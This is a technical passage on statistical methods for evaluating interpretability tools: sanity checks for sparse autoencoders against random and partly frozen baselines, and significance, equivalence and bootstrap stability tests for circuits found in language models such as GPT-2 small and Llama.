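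Heap and colleagues' examples from random networks fit this explanation. One latent fires on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "tasks". A fourth fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". Its automatic description is about people or entities with authority over something, which is plainly wrong.

SAE researchers gave a similar explanation in replies to the first version of the study. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe automatically. The thread also quotes a check that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The researchers found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the others.

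A good average interpretability score is therefore weak evidence of learned computation. SAEs on trained networks may still find more than SAEs on random ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim otherwise.

### Freezing part of the SAE at random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

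- **Frozen Decoder.** The decoder directions stay at random values, and training adjusts everything else. In the version used for the main results, the random directions follow the covariance of real activations.
- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder directions stay at random values. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The decoder directions start at random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder trains freely.

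The paper's summary says that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Each pair uses whichever baseline did best on that score. No single baseline did well on all of them, as the results for one SAE design (BatchTopK) on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
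|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On interpretability, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88. With the Frozen Encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the strongest baseline on three of the four scores, but it is also the least random. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point $w_0$ can be written as $0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$, where training chooses $u$. It can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a frozen direction has almost no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature,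 but this doesn't rule out partial alignment, which may be enough for a good score. Their stricter versions are more convincing. With a minimum similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, training can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a true feature, and causal editing still scored 0.681.

Sparse probing depends only on when latents fire, which the trained encoder determines, and doesn't use the decoder. This helps explain the Frozen Decoder's good result on it.

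### No difference detected, or shown to be equal?

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE and baseline from three seeds and tested whether the fully trained SAE was better. They made 30 comparisons on each metric, covering two SAE designs, three layers and five versions of the baselines. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on sparse probing and 20 on causal editing. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30, so it is too strong to say that the baselines generally match fully trained SAEs. On causal editing, however, the Soft-Frozen Decoder showed no significant difference from the fully trained SAE in any of its six comparisons.

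Even there, failing to find a difference doesn't show that the scores are equal. For causal editing in the table above, the fully trained SAE's lead is −0.008, and the standard deviations between seeds are 0.049 and 0.038. With three seeds each, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −0.11 to 0.09. For sparse probing, its lead over the Frozen Decoder is 0.029, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.08. Random guessing would score 0.5, so a lead of 0.08 would be more than a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. To show that two SAEs are equivalent, a researcher must choose a negligible gap beforehand and then show that the whole interval lies within it. With a limit of 0.03, neither comparison shows equivalence.

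Some of the other causal-editing comparisons had little chance of showing a difference. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the target fact and 1 for preserving the other fact. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and all the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These results may just mean that no SAE allowed useful edits at that layer.

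Korznikov and colleagues ran the interpretability comparison only once, on 200 latents per SAE, so it has no interval over seeds. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE repeatedly with a similar test, also on 200 latents, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.01. If the noise is similar here, chance could plausibly produce a gap of up to about 0.03 between two single runs.

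A confidence interval over SAEs trained from different seeds shows whether a gap would persist if someone trained the SAEs again, while an interval over datasets shows whether it would persist for other concepts. Suppose a trained SAE's lead on five probing datasets is 0.06, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01. The average is 0.028, but the 95% interval for datasets of this kind runs from −0.01 to 0.06. With 113 independent datasets and the same average and spread, it would run from 0.023 to 0.033. One version of sparse probing uses 113 datasets, and Chanin found it the most reliable of the benchmarks he tested. A researcher making a claim about both new SAEs and new concepts should resample seeds and datasets together.

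### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the right features by testing it on artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each example from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the data.

When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most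 common. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features that produced them.

This doesn't mean SAEs on language models miss more than 90% of features. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 on average, so features are easy to confuse. TopK's success also didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen baselines were again competitive.

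*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.15. Some features can fire only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting their matching features, while probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974. F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of a feature's occurrences that the latent catches. The SAE design with the best reconstruction was poor at finding the features, so reconstruction was misleading on this second synthetic dataset too. But an F1 of 0.88 is a much less damaging result than a recovery rate of 7–9%.

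### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Chanin used this synthetic data to check the benchmarks themselves. He trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels, and measured how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. A good benchmark should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this measure does. He also added an artificial SAE that was perfect by construction and three damaged ones, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled between latents.

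Sparse probing did well on features that the SAEs had room to learn, where the correlation between its ranking and the true one was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. Its scores hit a ceiling on the simplest tasks with 16 latents, where nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 although their true quality varied widely.

Two other benchmarks did badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents most important for one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for other classes are unharmed. At its standard setting, its correlation with true quality was −0.03. Even if the 35 SAEs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.36 to 0.31, so a modest positive correlation is still possible. Spurious Correlation Removal measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier. It ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the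 35 trained ones, which is a clear failure regardless of sample size. When it removed 500 latents instead of 10, better SAEs tended to score worse (correlation −0.64).

Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin couldn't test either on synthetic data. He did apply two kinds of damage to an SAE for Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Interpretability | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
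|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Decoder directions shuffled | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same number of active latents | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruined the SAE's reconstruction but barely changed its interpretability and sparse probing scores, because neither score uses the decoder. These scores therefore aren't evidence that decoder directions are meaningful. The SAE with random weights scored lower on all three benchmarks, but its 0.744 on sparse probing is still far above guessing, so a trained SAE's score means little without this baseline.

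### Poor features or insensitive scores?

Both explanations are partly right. The case against the scores is stronger, because Chanin showed directly that some benchmarks rank a perfect SAE too low or ignore half of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues also describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. The scores still separate a trained SAE from a wholly random one fairly well, but they have more trouble with SAEs that are only partly random.

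There is also evidence that the features themselves are imperfect. SAEs did worse than supervised probes even on synthetic data that suited them, where every feature was a direction. The features also vary between training seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), an SAE trained from a second seed contained a match for 91.8% of the first SAE's directions when each had 512 latents, but for only 54.5% when each had 32,768.

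Longer training makes SAEs from different seeds agree more, up to a point. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu compared SAEs from different seeds with random dictionaries. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 2.44 times the random level. Researchers who stop training when reconstruction levels off may be testing SAEs that haven't finished learning. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens on GPT-2 and found that the share of unstable features fell early but levelled off above zero.

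The clearest positive result comes from image models. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched latents between SAEs from different seeds and used ablations to test whether a match could replace the original. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed.

Beating that null rules out random pairing, but the matches could still come from structure in the input. Latents for single words, or for simple patterns in images, might recur across seeds even when the SAEs are trained on a network with random weights. To check for this, a researcher could train pairs of SAEs on several such networks and count how many of their matches pass the same test.

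## Testing a circuit against random circuits

A faithfulness score, like an SAE benchmark score, needs a baseline. The first description of the indirect-object circuit reported a score of 0.2, and it was unclear whether that was good. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) addresses this problem with five significance tests for circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing against null models and calls this work the closest existing version of that approach.

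### The network as a graph

The tests treat a network as a computational graph. Its nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers (which process each token separately), and the network's input and output. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output is an input to the second. A circuit is a set of edges connecting the network's input to its output, and the circuit's complement is all the other edges.

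A task consists of a set of prompts and a score. For the prompt "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the keys to", the score $s$ is the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". A logit is the raw number a network computes for a token before converting it to a probability. A score of 3 means "Anna" is about 20 times as probable as "Tom".

To run a circuit by itself, the researcher has to feed something into the edges outside it. Shi and colleagues usually run the network on a corrupted prompt, with other names in place of Anna and Tom, and use the activations from that run. The faithfulness score of a circuit $C$ is the average squared gap between its score and that of the full network $M$:

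$$F(M,C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(s(M(x)) - s(C(x))\big)^2\right].$$

Lower values of $F$ are better. If the network scores 4 and 3 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 on both, $F$ is 0.5. Knocking out a circuit means running its complement instead.

### Three tests of an ideal circuit

The equivalence test counts the prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the full network. If they perform equally well, the circuit should win about half the time. With $\theta$ for the probability that it wins, the null hypothesis is $|\theta - \tfrac12| < \epsilon$, and Shi and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.1. The test statistic $t$ is the distance between the observed share of wins and one half. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least this large if $\theta$ is at the edge of the tolerated range:

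$$p = \sum_{k:\,|k/n - 1/2|\,\ge\, t}\binom{n}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{n-k}.$$

A small p-value means the circuit and the network differ, but the test doesn't account for the size of the differences. A circuit that scored 0.001 lower than the network on every prompt would fail, while one slightly better on half the prompts and far worse on the rest would pass.

The independence test checks whether the network can still do the task after the researcher knocks out the circuit. Its null hypothesis is that the complement's score is statistically independent of the full network's. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) gives as

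$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{Tr}(KHLH).$$

The matrix $K$ records how similar the complement's scores are for each pair of prompts, $L$ does the same for the full network, and $H$ subtracts averages. HSIC is large when prompts that get similar scores from the complement also get similar scores from the network, so it can detect curved relationships that a correlation would miss. The p-value comes from a permutation test that shuffles the network's scores among the prompts.

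The complement can still do the task well even if its score is independent of the network's. If it favored "Anna" by the same large margin on every prompt, its score would be constant and therefore independent of the network's. The circuit would pass the test even though the network could still do the task without it. A report should therefore also give the complement's accuracy.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The effect of an edge $e$ is the average change in the circuit's score when the researcher removes it:

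$$\delta(e,C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x)) - s(C_{-e}(x))\big|.$$

Judging whether an edge's effect is small requires a comparison with edges that don't matter. Shi and colleagues create these by adding a random path to the circuit, which they assume contributes nothing, and then removing one of the new edges from this "inflated" circuit. The null hypothesis is that the effect of the tested edge exceeds the effects of more than 90% of these added edges. Rejecting it means that the edge is unnecessary, and the circuit fails if it has even one such edge.

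A Bonferroni correction accounts for testing every edge. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 963 edges in the indirect-object circuit, so the corrected p-value cut-off is about 0.00005. With 10,000 added edges for comparison, an edge is unnecessary if its effect is larger than those of fewer than about 8,880 added edges. Without the correction the limit would be about 8,950, so the correction makes little difference with a comparison sample this large.

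### What the ideal tests found

Shi and colleagues tested two synthetic circuits and four that researchers had discovered. The synthetic ones come from Tracr, a program that compiles code into a Transformer, so the correct circuit is known. One reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are "x".

Two of the discovered circuits are in GPT-2 small. One is the indirect-object circuit, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The remaining two are in smaller Transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

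| Circuit | Share of prompts on which it beats the network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | always ties | passes | passes ($p$ = 1.000) | passes |
| Induction | 3% | fails | passes ($p$ = 0.669) | passes |
| Indirect object | 24% | fails | fails ($p$ = 0.01) | fails |
| Greater-than | 7% | fails | fails ($p$ = 0.000) | fails |
| Docstring | 10% | fails | fails ($p$ = 0.01) | unclear |

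The caption of the original results table says that a tick means the test rejected the null hypothesis, which is backwards. By the definitions in the text, rejection means that a circuit is not equivalent, not independent or not minimal, so a tick must mean that the test did not reject. The p-values confirm this, since the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669.

The docstring entry is unclear because Shi and colleagues report conflicting results. They write in the main text that this circuit passes the minimality test, but in the appendix that only the induction and synthetic circuits pass and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the added ones.

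Shi and colleagues counted the synthetic circuits as passing the equivalence test without running it, because these circuits perform identically to the network by design. A circuit that always ties with the network has a win rate of zero, which would make the null hypothesis false if taken literally, so anyone who uses this test needs a rule for ties.

### Weak data help a circuit pass

In these three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the desirable property, and the circuit passes if the test fails to reject that hypothesis. A circuit can therefore pass just because there is too little data.

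Suppose a circuit would beat the network on 75% of all possible prompts, well outside the tolerated range of 40% to 60%. With 20 prompts, the equivalence test rejects only if the circuit wins at least 17 times or at most 3 times. This happens about 23% of the time, so the circuit passes about 77% of the time. With 100 prompts, the test would reject about 93% of the time. The indirect-object circuit's win rate of 24% is about as far from 50% as 75% is, so it would probably have passed too with only 20 prompts.

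The same problem affects the induction circuit's passing result on the independence test. Its dataset had 40 text sequences, and with that many pairs of scores, even the standard test for a linear correlation would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about 47% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss real differences.

The Bonferroni correction also favours the circuit in the minimality test, because it makes each edge harder to declare unnecessary. This effect grows with the number of edges in the circuit.

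To fix this, the researcher can make a meaningful difference the null hypothesis, so that they have to demonstrate equivalence. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). For the win rate $\theta$, the two null hypotheses are $\theta \le 0.4$ and $\theta \ge 0.6$. If the researcher rejects both at the 5% level, they can conclude that $\theta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within these limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

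TOST makes small samples a disadvantage for the circuit. With 20 prompts, no result could show equivalence, not even exactly 10 wins, because a circuit with a true win rate of 60% gets 10 or fewer wins 24% of the time. With 100 prompts, only 49, 50 or 51 wins would show equivalence. If the circuit and the network are equally good, it takes about 210 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing it.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses TOST to compare nonlinear probes with linear ones on ten models. It averages over training seeds so that each model counts once, and declares equivalence if the 90% interval for the average difference lies within ±0.03. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points and also reports results for 3 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the choice of margin matters.

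The same reversal works for the other two ideal tests. For one, a researcher can require the interval for the complement's accuracy to lie below a preset limit. For the other, the researcher can count an edge as necessary only if its effect is demonstrably larger than the effects of 90% of the added edges.

### How many edges can go

Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the discovered circuits one by one, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The greater-than circuit could lose about 50% of its edges without becoming less faithful, and the indirect-object circuit about 20%. The indirect-object circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, probably because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

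Testing edges one at a time can mislead. If two edges carry the same information, each looks unnecessary, but removing both could break the circuit. Two edges that cancel each other can both look necessary, even though the circuit would work just as well with both removed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore distinguishes a locally minimal circuit, which breaks if any one component is removed, from circuits that meet stronger definitions of minimality.

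The only certain check is to try every subset, which is possible only for tiny circuits. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, and one with 400 edges has $2^{400}$. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained networks to concentrate a behaviour in as few edges as possible, then tested every subset of the 19 smallest circuits. Eleven had no smaller subset that still did the task to within five percentage points of the full network's accuracy. Seven of the other eight had one to three removable edges, and in the eighth, 3 of the 12 edges were enough. These circuits belong to retrained networks, so the results don't show how close to minimal an ordinary circuit is. All 48 circuits tested for joint effects contained at least one pair of edges whose combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects.

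### Random circuits as the reference

The remaining two tests are less demanding because they compare the candidate with random circuits rather than with an ideal. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by combining random paths from the input to the output until the circuit has at least a chosen number of edges.

The sufficiency test compares faithfulness. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate is more faithful than a random circuit with a probability below some quantile $q^*$, which Shi and colleagues set to 0.9. The statistic is the number of random circuits the candidate beats. With 100 random circuits and a true probability of exactly 0.9, this number follows a binomial distribution, and

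$$P(\text{at least } 95) = 0.058, \qquad P(\text{at least } 96) = 0.024.$$

At the 0.05 level, the candidate must therefore beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. A candidate that is better than 95% of all random circuits will pass only about 44% of the time, while one that is better than 99% will almost always pass.

Passing the test shows only that the candidate is in the top tenth of random circuits. With 1,000 random circuits, it must beat about 916 to pass. The Monte Carlo p-value from the section on null models is stricter with that many, because it falls below 0.05 only if the candidate beats at least 951. With 100 random circuits, both methods require beating at least 96.

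The partial necessity test does the same for knockouts. Its null hypothesis is that there is at most a 0.9 probability that knocking out the candidate does more damage than knocking out a random circuit. The random circuits can come from the candidate's complement or from the whole network. Circuits from the whole network may share edges with the candidate.

Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from its complement. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole network, this held for all but the docstring circuit. In the sufficiency test, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the network's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than those with 30%. The results support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the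 discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

### How easy is the comparison?

Beating random circuits of equal size is a weak test of a circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies a network with 32,491 edges, so a 963-edge circuit would contain 3% of them. Suppose a task depends on three particular edges. If every edge is equally likely to be included, a random 963-edge circuit contains all three about once in 38,000 draws. A candidate with those three edges and 960 useless ones would easily pass the sufficiency test.

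Using larger random circuits makes the test harder to pass, but it favours candidates with many edges. Geng and colleagues count only 24 edges in the docstring circuit. A random circuit that includes each edge of the network with 90% probability has an 8% chance of containing all 24, but practically no chance of containing all 963 edges of the indirect-object circuit. (Random paths don't include all edges equally often, so these figures are only a guide.) The indirect-object circuit's success against such large random circuits may therefore partly reflect its size.

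Shi and colleagues suggest a better benchmark. If the network performs the task only through the candidate circuit, a random circuit should match the candidate's faithfulness only when it contains the candidate. So the share of random circuits that match the candidate's faithfulness should be about equal to the share that contain the candidate. The induction circuit comes closer to this benchmark than the docstring circuit, although the two look similar in the sufficiency test.

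Comparing a circuit with circuits for other tasks is a stricter test than comparing it with random ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. But with one of their two extraction methods, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the circuits of the other tasks. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits evidently contain important parts of the model, but many of these parts matter for every task. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

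The researcher must also count size the same way for the candidate and random circuits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, point out that many studies keep all outgoing edges of every node in a circuit, not just the edges the search selected. In their experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It can raise a random circuit's apparent accuracy by a similar amount, and if the random circuit's edges are spread over many nodes, the circuit may include most of the network. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, uniform random draws of 1,000 or more edges touched all 156 of the network's components, so they could not be used to test claims about which components a circuit contains.

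The candidate circuit also has an advantage over a random one because it is usually the best of many considered in a search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this with a permutation test that swaps labels within matched pairs of inputs and repeats the entire search for important heads after each permutation. According to the paper, passing this test still doesn't show that a set of heads is minimal or unique.

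### The prompts are a sample too

The binomial test, like the test against random networks, treats the random circuits as a sample but the prompts as fixed. An unusual set of prompts can therefore bias all the comparisons in favour of the candidate circuit.

Suppose the candidate's faithfulness score is 1.0 on 50 prompts, and the scores of 100 random circuits are between 1.05 and 1.15. The candidate beats all 100, which gives a p-value of about 0.00003. But if the candidate's lead over a typical random circuit varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the average lead of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.14 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.38. On another 50 prompts, the candidate could easily lose to most of the random circuits.

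The remedy is again to bootstrap the prompts, and the test should also use prompts that weren't used to find the circuit. Gao and Gao (2026) did both in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, which studies how language models learn from examples in the prompt to label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". They measured performance by the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. They chose a set of heads using one sample of prompts and tested it on another. Ablating these heads reduced the margin by 0.74, while ablating a random set of the same size from the same layers raised it by 0.02.

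### The replacement value can decide the result

All of these tests depend on what the researcher feeds into the missing edges. When Shi and colleagues used activations from corrupted prompts, they found that knocking out the entire network did less damage than knocking out just the circuit, for both the indirect-object and greater-than circuits. This didn't happen when they used zeros. A plausible explanation is that the rest of the network contains heads that make the right answer less likely. Knocking out only the circuit leaves those heads active, so the score can fall further than when the whole network is knocked out. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

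Gao and Gao show that the replacement can also determine whether a circuit beats a random one. They kept the heads they had identified and replaced the output of all other heads at the last position of the prompt, either with averages over ordinary text or with values from similar prompts that used the same two labels. For rare words as labels, the margins were:

| Replacement | Full network | Identified heads | Random heads | No heads |
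|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary text | 1.13 | −0.79 | −0.83 | −0.82 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The identified heads did no better than random heads or none at all with averages over ordinary text, but kept more than half of the margin with matched prompts. Part of the improvement may come from the second row's slightly larger set of identified heads, but Gao and Gao attribute the failure in the first row to the replacement. Averages over ordinary text were so far from the heads' usual outputs that the later layers received inputs unlike any they normally process. Even with matched prompts, the random heads did no better than no heads, which again shows that they are easy to beat.

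No replacement method is reliably the best. Geng and colleagues made variants of known circuits by swapping some of their edges for others, keeping the size the same. They then compared pairs of circuits to check whether the more faithful one also did better on new prompts. On the greater-than task, doing better meant completing more sentences with a valid later year, and on the indirect-object task it meant agreeing more often with the full network's answers. When they compared the original greater-than circuit with its variants, the more faithful circuit did worse in 1.7% of pairs when they measured faithfulness using averages, and in 55.6% when they used zeros. For the indirect-object circuit, the figures were 33.9% with averages and 3.9% with zeros.

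Geng and colleagues always measured performance on the new prompts using activations from other prompts, which gives an advantage to faithfulness scores that use the same replacement. With that replacement, the error rates were 1.7% and 4.4%. This advantage can't explain the reversal between averages and zeros, since neither method has it. A circuit's rank among random circuits could also depend on the replacement, so a researcher should repeat the test with at least two kinds and report all the results.

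## Measuring how much a circuit changes when the data are resampled

The tests in the previous section take a circuit as given, so they don't show whether the search that produced it would return the same edges on another thousand prompts for the same task. If it would not, a statement such as "the circuit for this task contains this edge" partly describes the prompts the researcher happened to use.

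Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as estimation. For each prompt, a discovery method scores how much each edge affects the network's output. It then combines the scores across the dataset, usually by summing or averaging, and keeps the edges with the largest results. The standard errors of the averages shrink as the dataset grows, but selection turns each continuous score into a yes-or-no decision, so a tiny change in the averages can replace one edge with another.

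Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.050 and 0.048, and the circuit has room for only one of them. Each effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation equal to its average. With 100 prompts, each measured average has a standard error of about 0.005. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will have the larger measured average about 39% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 3,250 prompts.

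### Edge attribution patching

Measuring every edge's effect exactly requires a separate run of the network for each edge and prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Attribution patching requires less computation. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes it as a linear approximation to activation patching.

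Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this to edges. It runs the network on a clean prompt and on its corrupted twin, then makes one backward pass to get the gradient, which is the rate at which the task score $s$ changes with each activation. If $a_e$ is the activation carried by edge $e$, the edge's score is

$$\text{EAP}(e) = \left(a_e^{\text{clean}} - a_e^{\text{corrupt}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_e}.$$

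Three passes per prompt therefore give approximate effects for all edges at once.

The approximation fails when the task score doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose an activation is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, and the task score rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. Patching in the corrupted value would lower the task score by 1, but the gradient at the clean value is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over many points between the corrupted and clean inputs. If the activation rises evenly between them, the average gradient is 1/3 and the edge's score is $3 \times 1/3 = 1$, which is correct.

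The researcher must still turn the scores into a circuit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, notes that keeping the top $n$ edges can leave no path from input to output. A greedy search backwards from the output avoids this. The researcher must also decide whether to rank edges by value, which favours those that help with the task, or by magnitude, which also selects edges that hurt it.

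### How to bootstrap a circuit

These steps extend the bootstrap from probe scores to a whole circuit search:

1. Fix the network, the task score, the replacement activations, the scoring method and the selection rule.
2. From the $n$ prompts, draw $n$ with replacement, keeping each clean prompt with its corrupted twin. If prompts are related, draw whole groups.
3. Repeat the entire search on the new dataset, including any choice of circuit size.
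4. Do this at least 100 times.
5. Compare every pair of circuits, and record how often each edge appears.

If a method averages scores over prompts and its replacement values don't depend on the rest of the dataset, the researcher can store each prompt's scores and average them again for each resampled dataset. Each resampled dataset leaves out about 37% of the prompts, which the researcher can use to test the faithfulness of the circuit found on that dataset.

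The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose three searches return the edges {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 6, 7}. The first two circuits share three of five edges, so their index is 0.6. The third shares two of six edges with each of the others, which gives an index of 0.33. The average over the three pairs is 0.42, even though edges 1 and 2 appear in all three circuits.

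A hundred circuits make 4,950 pairs, but they all come from one dataset, so treating the pairs as independent would make the standard error far too small.

Two random circuits with $k$ of a network's $N$ edges share $k^2/N$ edges on average, so their Jaccard index is about

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k}{2N-k}.$$

Two random circuits of 30 edges each, drawn from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.0005. The expected index is 0.015 for circuits of 963 edges, the size of the indirect-object circuit, and one third for circuits containing half of all edges. This baseline is easy to beat, because most edges may rarely be selected in a search. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small under many settings, and together these circuits contained only 464 distinct edges. Two random sets of 30 drawn from those 464 would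 have an expected index of about 0.03.

### How stable EAP-IG circuits are

For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues compared exact edge effects with EAP scores on individual prompts. The standard deviation of the exact effects was typically about half their mean, while that of the EAP scores often exceeded their mean. The approximation therefore adds noise to effects that already vary between prompts. Averaging over prompts reduces both. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 400 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, which is precise enough to decide whether a strong edge belongs in the circuit but not an edge near the cut-off.

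They then used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were greater-than, indirect object identification and subject–verb agreement, where the network must choose a verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. They used 100 bootstrap datasets, and also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The average Jaccard indices were:

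| Task and network | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
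| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their edges. This overlap is far above chance, but more than a quarter of each circuit's edges still depend on the sample.

The perfect score in the last task comes from a circuit with a single edge, and excluding that score lowers the bootstrap average to 0.50. The paraphrase average covers only five of the eight combinations. On those five, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

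Many of the Llama circuits also perform badly. In the bootstrap experiments on agreement, they gave a different answer from the full network on 75% to 80% of prompts, although their overlap was among the highest in the table. A search that always returned the same useless circuit would have a perfect Jaccard index, so a stability score means little without a faithfulness score.

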